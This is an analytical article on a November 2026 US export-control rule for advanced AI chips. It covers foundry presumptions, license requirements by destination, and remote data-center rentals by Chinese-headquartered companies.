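BIS removed the worldwide license requirement from § 742.6. It also removed several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights. The list of 18 allies and the national quantity limits have no purpose without the worldwide requirement. An exporter can now send H200s to a Polish company in Warsaw without a license, and no longer has to rely on a promise from BIS not to enforce the requirement.

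Two provisions remain: License Exception ACM, which covers manufacturing supply chains, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. BIS needs that worldwide scope for the new data center control. Without it, a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Frankfurt might not be subject to the EAR, in which case § 744.24 would not apply.

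The headquarters test also remains in effect, and BIS calls it an existing requirement in the new rule. The older dispute over how much of the worldwide requirement BIS was enforcing therefore matters mainly for shipments before November 19, 2026.

### Fewer ways around the foundry presumption

The January 2025 foundry rule gave TSMC and other manufacturers three ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip. For designers in certain countries, BIS no longer accepts the two that rely on a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company.

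*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (이, 2026), explains that the change applies if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five named countries. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order chips just below the transistor limit.

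The small company in the earlier example designs a camera chip with 15 billion transistors, far less powerful than an AI chip. If the company was in Singapore, TSMC could previously package the chip in Taiwan, attest to the transistor count and ship it without a license. Now the designer's status has to overcome the presumption that the chip is a controlled AI chip. A Singaporean company can't become an authorized designer, because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so it needs approval from BIS. Without that approval, TSMC has to treat the chip as controlled and get a license to send it to Singapore.

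Israel is a difficult case because it is in D:4, and designers in D:4 countries are listed without an exception. But BIS describes the affected designers as those in destinations that face a license requirement for AI chips, and Israel did not face one under the 2023 formula because it was also in A:6. The difference matters to Israel's many chip designers.

The November rule also partly closes the gap in the foundry rule that critics identified in May 2026. If TSMC classifies a chip as 3A090.a, it now needs a license to ship the chip to a front company in Singapore, because the rule lists Singapore as a destination. The gap would reopen if the front company moved to the Philippines, unless BIS added that country to the list.

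Legitimate manufacturers may lose some business under the new limits. According to 이, small designers without approved status were the main users of the closed routes. 이 also names six South Korean companies among the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung and Nepes. These companies can still package chips for the small designers, but their own check of the transistor count no longer removes the need for a license.

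### Who needs a license now

The following table applies to data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H200 and B200, when the buyer is not on the Entity List and no other end-use control applies.

| Destination | Headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or D:5 | US-headquartered buyer | Any other buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | License | License | License |
| Other covered D:1 and D:4 countries, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia | License | License | License |
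| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License | No license, with reporting | License |
| UAE | License | No license for eight named companies and their subsidiaries | License, except for the government and, until April 2027, G42 and Core42 |
| Most other countries, such as Germany, India and Poland | License | No license | No license |

Section 744.24 can add a license requirement wherever the table shows none. For example, an Indian company can buy 5,000 B200s for its own research without a license, but its supplier needs a license if the supplier knows the company will rent 1,000 of them to a customer in Beijing.

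The exemption for American companies applies only in the five named countries and, for eight companies, in the UAE. A Microsoft subsidiary therefore needs no license for its chips in Malaysia, which BIS named because of diversion. It does need one in Saudi Arabia, which is covered because of a much older concern about missiles.

The new requirement also simplifies one of the hardest cases under the headquarters test. If a company founded in China moves to Singapore, a supplier now needs a license to ship chips there whether or not the move was genuine. If the company orders the chips for a data center in Japan, the supplier still has to decide whether the move was genuine. That question also matters when the company is a cloud customer, because § 744.24 depends on the same facts.

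BIS reviews applications under the new data center control case by case, but in January it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' own data centers outside China. If BIS still applies that presumption, a Shanghai company has a better chance of renting H200s in Malaysia than of owning them there.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centers that Chinese companies were already using remotely. Wiley, by contrast, writes that US export controls did not prohibit such remote access before the rule.

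BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered company already needed a license anywhere in the world. The word "for" leaves room for disagreement about some contracts. Suppose that in 2025 a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H100s because a Shanghai company had agreed to rent all of them for three years. BIS could argue that the chips were for the Shanghai company from the beginning and that the supplier needed a license. The operator could answer that it owned and ran the chips and was selling a service that BIS had treated as outside the EAR since 2009.

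The operator's argument seems stronger for ordinary cloud services, where customers come and go and no particular chip is meant for any of them, than for a contract that reserves an entire data center for one customer. The new rule also supports the argument, because BIS would have had much less reason to write § 744.24 if large rentals to Chinese companies had generally needed licenses before.

If the 2025 sale was illegal, General Prohibition Ten could make it risky for companies other than the original suppliers to service or resell the chips. The operator might also have to disclose a possible past violation to apply for the license it now needs by February.

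### Who wrote the rule, and why in November

BIS (2026) said in its press release that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written it. This is unusual for a technical export regulation. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide license applications.

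The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal. But *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the government was already considering limits on remote use. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but it does not explain why the government wanted the control.

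BIS issued the 132-page rule without first inviting comments, relying on its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Johnson cites the nonprofit American Action Forum, which notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, four weeks before the deadline for existing data center services. BIS could still change the threshold, but an operator that waits for a change risks missing the deadline.

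### Reaction in Congress

Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the rule in a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, calling it "an important step" and saying that the most advanced American AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That is true of the B200, but BIS had already approved almost 880,000 other powerful chips (H200s and similar chips) for companies with Chinese ties. Those chips' combined TPP is more than 1,000 times the threshold for a single data center under the new control.
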